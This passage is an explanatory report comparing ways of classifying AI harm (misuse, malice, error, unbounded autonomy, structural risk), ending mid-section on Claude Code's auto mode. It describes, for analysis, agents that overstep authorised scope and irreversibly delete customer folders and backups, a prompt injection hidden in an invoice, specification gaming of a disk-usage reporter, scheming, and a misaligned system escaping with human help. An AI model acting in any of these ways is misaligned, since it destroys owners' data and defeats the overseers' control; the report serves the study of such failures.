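# Misuse, malice, incompetence and unbounded autonomy as sources of AI harm

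## Four sources of harm and the story of the enchanted broom

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm in several ways. A person may deliberately use an AI system to do damage. A person with no bad intentions may give a system a job it does not suit. The person or the system may make a mistake. A system may also do what someone asked but continue past every limit that person would have set, with nobody in a position to stop it. Researchers, regulators and companies classify these causes in different ways, and the classification matters in practice because different causes need different remedies. Vetting users may help against saboteurs, for example, but preventing software errors requires better software.

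The last of the four matters most for AI agents. In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending messages, to carry out a task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent pursues its goals "with little to no human oversight", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same phrase. This report leaves oversight out of the definition because whether anyone was watching is one of the things an investigator has to find out after an accident.

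### One deletion, four histories

Suppose an AI agent has deleted a company's folder of customer files. The deletion could have four quite different causes.

In the first, an employee who is about to lose his job takes revenge by ordering the agent to delete the folder, and it complies. In the second, an office manager takes an agent that the company bought for sorting e-mail attachments and sets it to tidy the customer archive. The agent removes whatever looks like a duplicate, and because the archive is mostly near-identical monthly statements, it removes most of the files. In the third, a technician asks an agent to clear out a test copy of the folder, but the copy and the live folder have almost the same name, and the agent deletes the live folder by mistake. In the fourth, the technician tells the agent to free disk space on a server and goes home. The agent deletes temporary files,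 which would have been enough, then old logs, then finished projects, then the customer folder. Each deletion frees disk space, but nobody is awake to see the last one, which nobody at the company would have approved.

The revenge case is one of malice, the wish to cause harm. Malice is a motive, so someone must have it. Here it is the employee, though in principle it could be an AI system, if the word applies to AI systems at all. The manager's case is one of misuse, a person's use of a system for a harmful end or outside its intended purpose. Misuse is a relation between a user and a tool, and it can be malicious or merely careless. The third case is one of incompetence, or plain error, in which a person or system causes harm by failing at what it was trying to do or misjudging the facts. The disk-space case is one of unbounded autonomy, in which a system acts on its task without an effective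 stopping point, limit of scope or overseer. Unbounded autonomy is a condition under which a tool works, rather than a motive or a failure.

A motive, a relation, a failure and a working condition are different sorts of thing, so one event can involve several of them. A working test, devised for this reference and not taken from any published classification, helps to tell them apart. It consists of four questions to ask about any harmful event.

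1. Did anyone want the harm?
2. Did someone use the tool outside its purpose?
3. Did the person or the tool fail at what it attempted?
4. Did the tool succeed by means, or to an extent, that nobody authorised and nobody could stop?

| History | 1. Wanted | 2. Outside purpose | 3. Failure | 4. Unauthorised and unstoppable success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Unsuitable job | No | Yes | Yes | No |
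| Wrong folder | No | No | Yes | No |
| Disk space | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the last two histories have exactly one yes answer. Anyone who acts on malice through an AI system misuses it by definition, so the first question covers a subset of the cases covered by the second. Careless misuse nearly always involves a failure too, because the user has misjudged what the tool can do. In the revenge case, the answer to the fourth question is no only because the employee is at the keyboard and could stop the agent, though he does not want to.

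The "no" under failure in the disk-space row is debatable. The technician could have specified a limit but did not, and many people would call that incompetent. But if every failure to foresee counted, the answer to the third question would be yes for every unwanted event, and the question would not help tell cases apart. Failure here therefore means failing at the thing attempted, and the technician wanted free space and got it. Someone concerned with blame or compensation might reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

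A single incident can involve all four sources of harm. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in material an agent reads divert it from its user's task to an attacker's. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists web pages, documents, pop-ups and form fields among the places where such instructions can be hidden. Suppose an outsider hides a line in an invoice, and an agent that handles invoices at night reads the line and deletes the customer folder. The outsider wanted the harm (malice) and used the tool in a way its owners never intended (misuse). The agent failed to tell an instruction from the text it was processing (incompetence), then carried out the order in full, with no authority from the company and nobody awake to interrupt it (unbounded autonomy). Because all four contributed, an investigator would waste time trying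 to identify one as the real source.

### Going further than asked

For the fourth source, unbounded autonomy, the authorised scope of a task is the set of actions, systems and data that the people in charge have allowed an agent to use for it. Overreach is an action in service of the task that goes beyond this scope. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this behaviour "overeager", as do researchers.

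Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give it an exact definition for agents that work on software. Let A be the set of actions that the user's request authorises, openly or by implication. For any action op, with the symbols for changes to the computer put into words:

Overeager(op) ≡ op ∉ A ∧ (op changes the state of the computer ∨ op reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive)

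Both conditions must hold. An agent that looks through ordinary files without permission does not qualify, and neither does one that plans a deletion but doesn't carry it out. Qu and colleagues' standard example is a casual request to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the access credentials for a live system. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest, whereas an overeager one deletes the backup too. Because the directory ends up tidy either way, they treat overreach as a problem of authorisation, separate from failures of capability. *SNARE* (2026), a later test built on the same idea, points out that any step can exceed the scope while the task still passes as complete, so a check on the finished result will miss the overreach.

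Most of the difficulty lies in determining A, because few users list what is off limits and someone has to work out what a request implied. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) takes real sessions between programmers and agents and has an AI system play out the next few turns. It uses the term "effective mandate" for the authorisation in force at the moment of each action. An open mandate covers the work it names, but once that work is done, later actions fall outside it. A general go-ahead also has limits. If a user approves a change before anyone knows that the file is locked, the approval does not extend to unlocking the file, however small or sensible the agent judges that step to be. On this reading, the technician's mandate to free disk space ended when there was enough space, well before the agent reached the customer folder.

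Lim and Neo also separate overreach from error with a rule they call an "incompetence carve-out". The AI model that grades the sessions must not mark an agent's conduct as flagrant if the agent appears to hold a false belief about the facts, for example that its copy had preserved the original. The conduct can still count as overreach. The carve-out does not cover an agent that knew the facts and judged the barrier safe to remove.

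Under this rule, the third and fourth histories of the invented case are close, and both could leave the same record of commands. The disk-space agent made a mistake if it thought the customer folder was a leftover copy, but it overreached if it knew what the folder was and deleted it because it had been told to free space. Only evidence of what the agent believed, such as its written reasoning, can settle which happened, and that evidence may be missing or misleading.

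Overreach alone does not amount to unbounded autonomy. The definition by Qu and colleagues does not include whether anyone could have intervened, and an agent can overstep in front of a user who stops it at once. Unbounded autonomy also requires a lack of oversight, meaning that no person or mechanism can notice what the system does and stop it in time. Speed alone can remove oversight. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors, includes the example of an agent with permission to delete that reads too much into an instruction, and notes that humans cannot meaningfully review each decision when an agent acts at machine speed. A technician who had stayed at his desk might have seen the customer folder disappear without having time to prevent it.

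One common precaution is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a system's actions from reaching the outside world. The agent would have emptied only a replica of the server if it had been running in one.

### Neighbouring terms

Misalignment is the broadest of the related terms. It refers to a system pursuing ends, or using means, that its developers or users did not intend, though definitions vary. Bengio and colleagues define it as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and they acknowledge that these may be the intentions of developers, users, a community or society as a whole. Whether a system counts as misaligned can depend on whose intentions are considered. In the revenge case, the agent did exactly what its user intended and the opposite of what the company intended.

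On most readings, misalignment includes overreach. It also includes scheming or sabotage, where a model works towards goals that diverge from the user's. Lim and Neo contrast this with overreach. An agent that deleted the customer folder to hide something from its owners would be scheming, and would be the nearest thing to malice in a machine. A third variety is specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a stated goal while defeating its purpose. An agent told to bring a disk below 80 per cent full might alter the program that reports the figure, without freeing the space the technician wanted. In the disk-space case he does get the space, but with ruinous consequences.

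Some authors use fewer categories. Bengio and colleagues describe a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and their glossary defines a malfunction as any failure to operate as the developer or user intended. The wrong-folder and disk-space cases would both count as malfunctions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the tools that developers build for agents, likewise defines mistakes and misalignment together as erroneous or unintended actions. A combined category may be good enough for counting what went wrong, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to prevent the next case, because teaching the agent to tell two folders apart would not have saved the files in the fourth history.

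The same study lists structural risk separately, as harm produced by incentives, competition or interaction among many actors, with no single actor clearly at fault. It predicts such harm from the large-scale use of agents as imperfect substitutes for human operators, but describes the risk as mostly theoretical so far. If every firm in an industry dismissed its night staff because its rivals had done so, lost folders would become common and no particular technician would be to blame. The four questions apply to one event at a time, so they would not reveal this pattern.

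### The broom

The usual picture of unbounded autonomy is much older than computers. In Goethe's 1797 ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), an old sorcerer goes out and his apprentice tries the magic himself, using the words and methods he has noted. He orders an old broom to stand on two legs, gives it a head, and sends it to the river with a pot to fetch water for a bath. The broom soon fills the tub and every basin. The apprentice tells it to stop, but he has forgotten the word that would turn it back into a broom. As water pours over the thresholds, he splits the broom in two with a hatchet, and both halves go on fetching water. He shouts for his master, who returns and sends the brooms into the corner with a single command, adding that only the old master may call them out as spirits, for his own purpose.

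The oldest known version is in Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus*, a Greek satire of the second century. A man named Eucrates overhears an Egyptian holy man's three-syllable spell, uses it to make a pestle carry water, and cannot turn it back into a pestle. Walt Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940) made the story famous worldwide, with Mickey Mouse as an apprentice who falls asleep while the broom works and later hacks it to pieces. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used the story in 1960 to warn about machines. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation applied it to the AI agents that broke out of their sandboxes that year.

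By the four-question test, the story involves misuse and incompetence as well as unbounded autonomy. There is no malice, because nobody wants the flood. The apprentice accuses the broom of spite ("Das ist Tücke!") and finds its face frightening, but it only carries water, as ordered. He misuses powers that serve the master's purposes, and he shows incompetence by forgetting the word that stops the broom. The broom itself makes no mistake and causes the disaster by succeeding at its task, which is why people remember the tale for unbounded autonomy and forget the other two sources of harm.

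The apprentice lacks three things, the first of which is a stopping point. He orders water to flow to the bath in a rich, full stream but gives no quantity, much as the instruction "free disk space" doesn't specify an amount. If he had asked for ten pots, forgetting the word to stop the broom would have done no harm.

He also has no working override to stop the job once it has started. Goethe's apprentice once knew the word but forgets it when he needs it, like an operator who cannot find the off switch in an emergency. Lucian's Eucrates never learned the word, because he heard only the spell that starts the pestle, and years later he admits that he still knows the trick "only half way". The difference matters for machines because the two failures need different remedies. Drills would help an operator who forgets, but in Eucrates's case someone should have noticed before starting that there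 was no way to stop.

The third thing missing is a remedy that does not multiply the problem. The hatchet splits the broom but leaves the spell in force, so two brooms now carry water under the same order. Similarly, if an agent's task sits in a shared queue, a technician can end one process while the task stays in the queue, and two new processes can pick it up. Repair can also fail if the agent has access to the means of repair. In one real deletion that Qu and colleagues cite, a coding agent erased the live database of a company called PocketOS during a migration in 2026. The agent also erased the backup, which was on the same volume.

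## Sorting harm by intent: accident, misuse and structure

The oldest way to sort the harm people do with tools is by intent. Safety engineers had worked out a detailed version of this for factories, ships and power stations well before AI researchers needed one. AI researchers began with a much cruder split between accident and misuse, and most of the later argument is about cases that fit neither.

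### Errors, violations and relying too much on machines

In 1990 the British psychologist James Reason divided unsafe acts into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives pressing the wrong button as an example of a slip and forgetting a step as an example of a lapse. In both cases the person had a sound plan but failed to carry it out correctly. In a mistake, a person does the wrong thing believing it to be right. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure.

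Reason did not count every bad outcome as an error. In a passage the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, he says a pedestrian hit by falling space debris fails to cross the street but has made no error. A good outcome does not prove good performance either, since a badly hit golf ball can bounce off a tree and land on the green.

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 persuaded James Reason that violations needed a category of their own. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his later book *The Human Contribution*, he describes mistakes by the planners and a slip by an operator who let the reactor's power fall too low. But just before the explosions, the operators deliberately shut down one safety system after another so that they could finish testing an electrical safety device.

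The scheme is easier to follow if "intent" is split into intent to act, intent to break a rule and intent to cause harm. A person can act intentionally without meaning to break a rule, and can break a rule intentionally without meaning any harm. Reason calls rule-breaking intended to cause damage "malicious circumvention", or sabotage.

| Type of act | Intended the action? | Intended to break a rule? | Intended the harm? |
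|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | No | No | No |
| Mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Violation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sabotage | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Slips, mistakes and violations need different remedies. According to HSE, training cannot eliminate slips but better equipment design makes them rarer, and training based on good procedures is the key to avoiding mistakes. Violations are rarely malicious and usually come from a wish to get the job done efficiently, so employers should check whether their rules are workable.

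Reason's best example of an unworkable rule comes from British Rail, which prohibited shunters (the workers who couple railway wagons) from standing between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Some coupling shackles were too short to connect except at the moment the wagons met and compressed the buffers, so shunters had to break the rule to do their job. Each year, some died between the buffers. Reason argues more generally that safety rules tend to multiply after accidents until they prohibit actions the job requires. An AI agent that unlocks a file without permission because it cannot otherwise finish its task is in a similar position, whether or not an agent can intend anything.

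He also reports a test of two theories of rule-breaking on 182 operators of a North Sea platform. Four factors, including how much opportunity workers saw to do the job another way and how well managers had planned it, explained 64 per cent of the variation in violations. A model based on supervision and punishment explained 20 per cent, and adding it to the four factors raised the total only to 67 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the four-factor model, because one of its factors was the worker's own estimate of how likely he was to break the rules. Even so, the result gives employers some reason to look at the work before they use penalties.

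Reason's categories describe people at work in general. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley provided a vocabulary for people working with automation, and their use of "misuse" can confuse readers from AI safety. They use the word to mean relying on automation too much, so that operators stop monitoring it properly or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is the opposite, neglecting automation that would help, often because it has given too many false alarms. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for how the change will affect the people who work with it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse.

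*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats misuse in this sense as inadvertent. In one of its cases, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew had used the system for its intended purpose, so in the opening section's terms this was a case of error and failed oversight rather than misuse.

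### The 2016 definition of an accident

AI safety researchers adopted only the last column of the table, which records whether anyone intended the harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the most influential statement of this approach, defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that poorly designed AI systems may show in real use. It also describes them as cases where a designer had a certain task in mind, but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". These definitions differ slightly, because people can expect a harm without intending it.

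"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" then sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its designers might give it the wrong objective. If they reward it only for speed and tidiness, it may knock over a vase in its way or switch off its vision so that it finds no mess. They might have the right objective but be unable to check the robot's behaviour against it often enough. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, yet it can't ask about every object. Or the fault might lie in how the robot learns, as when it experiments by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, or carries habits suited to an office onto a factory floor.

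The vase example is close to what the opening section called overreach. The robot completes its task but does damage that nobody authorised, because its objective covered the task but nothing else in the room. Amodei and colleagues considered giving such a robot a limited "budget" of impact, but found it hard to define what counts as a change to the environment. They mention autonomy separately, as a trend that makes accidents worse, because people may be unable to correct or oversee a system that controls machinery directly.

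Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems that it leaves to other research. A footnote separates security, where an adversary attacks a legitimate AI system, from abuse, where an adversary controls the AI system and uses it to attack. The meaning of "abuse" had thus changed since 1997, from thoughtless automation by managers to deliberate attack by criminals.

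The definition also leaves out most of the people around the machine. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the 2016 categories with real failures, including two fatal car crashes. Near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a lorry across its path. The driver could have overridden the system but was not ready to. Investigators found that the main causes included overreliance on automation, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road while its safety operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and investigators faulted the company's "inadequate safety culture".

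Both cars made technical errors, so neither crash shows that the 2016 categories were wrong. But the crashes do show that investigators who classify failures by the design process will look to the software when the most useful thing to fix may be elsewhere. Raji and Dobbe add that the 2016 framing assumes a benevolent designer, whereas companies sometimes build systems that they know will harm other people in some way.

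### Structural causes

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing risks into accident and misuse had become the prevailing approach in the field. They described misuse as unethical use, most clearly where the user is malicious, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. They objected that people using either category tend to consider only the last step in a chain of causes. An investigator who asks who misused the system or how it malfunctioned will be led towards punishing a user or improving the engineering, and will miss whatever made the harm likely.

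Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the example shows that a technology can contribute to a disaster without malfunction or abuse.

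The equivalent for AI concerns nuclear deterrence. Fear of retaliation deters a country from striking first if its enemy's missiles and submarines would survive to strike back. Better data analysis might let one side locate those weapons, and a government that fears losing them has a reason to escalate early in a crisis. This could happen even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this possibility as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.

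They suggest testing whether a harm needs a structural explanation by imagining a change in one person's behaviour. If the risk would have been about the same had a malicious user lacked access or an engineer been more careful, the cause lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking which skier set it off.

The Uber crash is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of pressure in the other direction, from the surroundings onto the technology. The car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had disabled that braking. They worried that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit. The crash is a mixed case by Zwetsloot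 and Dafoe's test. One engineer who insisted on leaving the emergency braking on might well have saved the woman's life, but the same pressures would have remained at Uber and probably at its rivals.

Other authors soon treated structure as a third category alongside accident and misuse. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks separately, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes structural risks among its four risk areas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses three similar categories, misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

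*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective one can take on any harm, rather than as a separate category. The Uber crash was partly an accident and also had structural causes. If a laboratory publishes a language model to build its reputation and propagandists then use it, the result is misuse with structural causes. Harm could also arise without malice or incompetence, if capable, well-meaning companies hand more and more control to AI systems because that is the only way to stay competitive. On this view, one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk and how much changing them would help, but it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

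The perspective reading seems better because it matches the evidence from the crash and lets investigators who find both a careless engineer and a bad incentive blame both. Its drawback is that it doesn't help with counting incidents, since every incident could have a structural cause.

### Questions about the creators

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tried to build a classification with no gaps. They borrowed the method from fault trees, diagrams that safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system can fail. Their tree applies to harm on the scale of a whole society, and it asks whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately. In practice this comes to five questions:

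1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, this is wilful indifference.
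5. Were they acting mainly for a state? The harm is state weaponisation if they were and criminal weaponisation if they were not.

The tree's first question, whether a technology's creators were unified, is enough to classify the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, and no single company had created the combination. Critch and Russell argue that in such cases a creator's intent may not exist, so they wanted to ask about unity before intent.

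In one invented story, a company called X-corp uses an automated system to test changes to its product and keep those that attract more users. The system learns to make users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the product benefits its users, but the business is profitable and it is never a convenient time to change. X-corp is a unified group, and it expected a large impact because it was trying to expand its user base enormously. Some of its employees anticipated the risk and warned about it. The company did not set out to hurt anybody, so the case counts as wilful indifference.

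The third answer is the doubtful one, because a company consists of many people and the tree does not specify whether a warning from junior staff counts as the company's expectation. If only the directors' beliefs count, a company could improve its classification by staying ignorant. X-corp would move up to "worse than expected", which sounds much more innocent, if its directors had avoided reading the complaints. In the story, an outside audit also fails because nobody can interpret the testing system.

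The tree also captures little about users or the AI system itself. If criminals repurpose a research prototype, the harm is classified as a bigger-than-expected impact if the original makers count as the creators, but as weaponisation if the criminals do. Whether the system stayed within its authorised scope doesn't affect the classification. Critch and Russell point out that covering every case does not make a classification useful, since one could also sort harms by whether they fell on a prime-numbered day of the month. Their tree is useful because it includes wilful indifference, a category that the division into accident and misuse had left unnamed.

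### The dispute over the word "accident"

A few months before the tree appeared, the AI researcher David Krueger argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the distinction hides this sort of conduct. His post is about existential risk ("x-risk"), here mainly the risk that AI causes human extinction. He expects companies to deploy dangerous systems recklessly unless regulation stops them, as he thinks happens with any technology whose harms fall on other people. Calling the result an accident, he argues, makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses people who should have known better, including some who did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted to destroy the world, which almost nobody does. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little extra risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

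Many people who replied denied that the word "accident" excuses anybody. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and also blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, cited the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, which assigned plenty of blame. Erich Grunewald noted that in aviation "accident" means roughly an unplanned and undesired loss.

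But some evidence supports Krueger. Olivier Coutu reported that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that no one is at fault. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) later defined accidents as harm that occurs even though developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices. That definition excludes negligence, where a developer doesn't intend harm but fails to take reasonable care.

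Krueger said Shah had made a good point, but he still feared that talk of accidents would lead people to think that developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. He also clarified that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only options. Byrnes agreed that the two are a poor dichotomy for existential risk, and gave the example of a war in which AI systems on both sides wipe out humanity in the crossfire. This could happen without either side misusing its system, and with each system doing what its generals asked. Seb Farquhar suggested that harm from negligence falls between accident and misuse, which would make Krueger's view compatible with most of his critics' views.

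Byrnes defended a narrower distinction, between an AI system that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does what they never wanted. He had found that newcomers assume any talk of AI catastrophe is about villains, and he thought they needed some way to learn that an AI system could cause a catastrophe its designers never wanted. Krueger replied that intentions are incomplete specifications, so the distinction is less clear than it looks. Rob Bensinger objected to replacing "accident" with "recklessness" because engineers who did not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for someone else.

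### The developer who knew

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an agent that maintains servers. Before the launch, its testers report that the agent sometimes deletes files it has no permission to touch when told to free disk space. Requiring approval for each deletion would prevent most of this but would take three months to build, and a rival is about to release a similar product. The managers launch on time. A month later, after a customer's technician has gone home for the night, the agent deletes the customer folder.

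The four questions from the opening section have the same answers here as in the original disk-space case, because they cover only the event. Anyone who wants to assign responsibility also has to ask what the managers knew beforehand.

Under the 2016 definition, the deletion is an accident if accidents need only be "unintended", but it may not be one if they must also be "unexpected". In Critch and Russell's tree, it would be wilful indifference if the company sold enough copies for the damage to count as societal. Legal categories allow more precision. A comment under the *Clarifications* post lists five: intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance that someone should have known about) and accident. The managers were reckless because they knew that the agent might delete the wrong files. They would have been negligent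 if they had skipped the tests, and the harm would have been a case of oblique intent if the tests had shown that every installation would lose files.

Krueger is right that dividing harm into accident and misuse leaves out an important group of cases, and "negligence" alone doesn't cover all of them. His claim about the connotations of "accident" holds for only some audiences, which is a good reason to state what the developer knew instead of relying on the word. His further claim that the large majority of existential risk from AI is "structural" is harder to defend, because *Clarifications*, the post he recommends as a primer, gives good reasons not to measure structural risk as a share of the total.

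Shah's worry about the term "structural" also still applies. The managers hurried because their rival had launched, and if any other managers would have done the same, a rule that binds both companies will protect customers better than dismissing these managers. But they had the testers' report and could have waited three months.

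## Sorting harm by who acted and what the system knew

The split between accident and misuse depends on what people intended, and Critch and Russell's tree depends on what they expected. Neither accounts for what the AI system knew. That mattered little while most systems only labelled pictures or recommended films. But an agent takes many steps unsupervised, and its written reasoning may show that it recognised a step as off limits before taking it. Newer classifications treat the system as an actor alongside the people. They differ on how much its knowledge should count, so whether a company is right to say that its models are not misaligned can depend on which classification is used.

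A single case makes them easier to compare. In the opening section, a technician told an agent to free disk space and went home, and the agent eventually deleted the customer folder. Suppose its written reasoning survives and shows that it knew the folder held live records and that nobody had approved the deletion. The agent hid nothing and got no facts wrong. It went ahead because the folder was large and its task was to free space.

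### Three questions about cause

The broadest scheme comes from a group led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered the risks listed in existing frameworks into a database, which by March 2026 held 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They sort each risk by three questions about its cause:

1. Did a human or an AI system cause it?
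2. Was it intentional?
3. Did it occur before or after the system's deployment?

Each question also allows the answer "other", for instance where a risk comes from people and AI systems interacting.

Slattery and colleagues call a harm "intentional" if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even if nobody wants it. This puts a company that sells a product it expects to injure some buyers in the same category as a saboteur, whereas Critch and Russell's tree separates wilful indifference from weaponisation.

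The questions about cause and intent are enough to tell the four deletions apart. The vengeful employee is a human acting intentionally, and the office manager with the unsuitable tool is a human acting unintentionally. The agent that confused two folders is an AI system acting unintentionally. The disk-space agent is an AI system acting intentionally, because it expected the folder to disappear. But the technician didn't expect that, and the definition doesn't specify whose expectation counts. An agent that deleted the folder to hide evidence of its actions would get the same three answers, so the classification can't distinguish overreach from scheming.

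Of the 1,480 risks with enough detail to classify, 42 per cent were attributed to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35 per cent. A risk enters the database when someone lists it, whether or not it has ever happened, so these figures show what framework writers worry about. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning a risk to either humans or AI simplifies cases where both contribute, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

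The three questions also leave out whether the system succeeded. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) adds competence as a separate dimension, since a model can succeed at something people don't want or fail at something they do want. Chin scores six large-scale risks on seven dimensions, including intent, competence and the entity that acts. He describes a sudden loss of control to a very capable AI system as competent and AI-caused, but leaves its intent "variable" because the system doesn't have to mean any harm to make and carry out a plan that ends in catastrophe.

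The disk-space agent has the same profile on a tiny scale. Chin also matches remedies to dimensions, suggesting checks on who the customers are for intentional harm and tests of what systems can do for competent ones. Neither remedy would replace the other, which is a good reason to treat intent and competence separately. He concedes that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

The three groups in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are broader. The disk-space deletion counts as a malfunction there, though most people would take the word to mean something is broken. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, malfunctions also include reliability problems and possible loss of control. IISD gives the heading for misuse as "malicious use", so the office manager's case has no obvious place. His deletion would presumably count as a malfunction too, even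 though he chose the wrong tool.

### DeepMind's four areas

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups harms into four areas of risk by what might prevent them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that matches at least the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper is about harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, but the four areas apply to AI harm in general.

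| Area | Definition | Example or typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker uses it to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | It gives confident answers that pass human checks, knowing they are wrong |
| Mistakes | A short sequence of outputs directly causes harm, and the system did not know it would | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that it does not know needs maintenance |
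| Structural risks | Harm arises among many people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture |

The definition of structural risk resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, in which we imagine one person behaving differently, but we can also imagine changing the AI system.

Each area has its own remedies. DeepMind addresses misuse by testing models for dangerous capabilities, restricting access to the models, monitoring for suspicious use and protecting the models from theft. It plans two defences against misalignment. The first is to train the system well, which requires people who can judge its work, helped by other AI systems when the work is too hard to judge alone. The second is to limit and monitor the system as a security team would an untrusted insider, in case the training fails.

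For mistakes, the paper recommends more capable systems, gradual deployment, automatic checks on each action, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. It then sets mistakes aside, arguing that ordinary safety engineering should make them much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. It also sets aside structural risks, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone.

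Whether a harm counts as a mistake or misalignment therefore depends on what the system knew. If the power-grid agent had read the maintenance notice and overloaded the line anyway to meet demand, the same blackout would be misalignment. Deleting the customer folder would be too. DeepMind's definition mentions only the developer's intent, and the technician set the limits in the folder case, but a company that sells an agent presumably intends it to respect its customers' limits.

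DeepMind uses "knowingly" very broadly. The term covers a bias that training has made instinctive, as well as a system that believes, because of its training, that a harmful act is good and its developers are wrong. Misalignment in this sense doesn't require the system to conceal anything, so it includes more than deception.

This broad definition of knowing makes it harder for investigators to rule knowledge out. An agent might delete large folders out of trained habit, without mentioning permission in its reasoning, and still count as knowing. Although written reasoning can help show that an agent knew, investigators can't conclude that it didn't know just because such reasoning is absent.

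The areas also overlap and leave gaps, as the paper acknowledges. In its example of an overlap, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company. The revenge case could be another. The employee misused the agent, and if the agent understood that its developer would forbid the deletion, it also knowingly caused harm.

The word "short" in the definition of mistakes leaves a gap. If an agent worked all night through hundreds of steps and never realised that they added up to something harmful, its conduct would fit neither mistakes nor misalignment. This gap matters more than it might seem to, because people increasingly want agents for long unsupervised runs.

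### A helpful agent that exceeds its permission

Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts the same harms differently. Claude Code is an agent that writes software on a user's computer. By default, it asks before it runs commands or changes files, but users who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve. In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier approves or blocks the riskier actions for the user.

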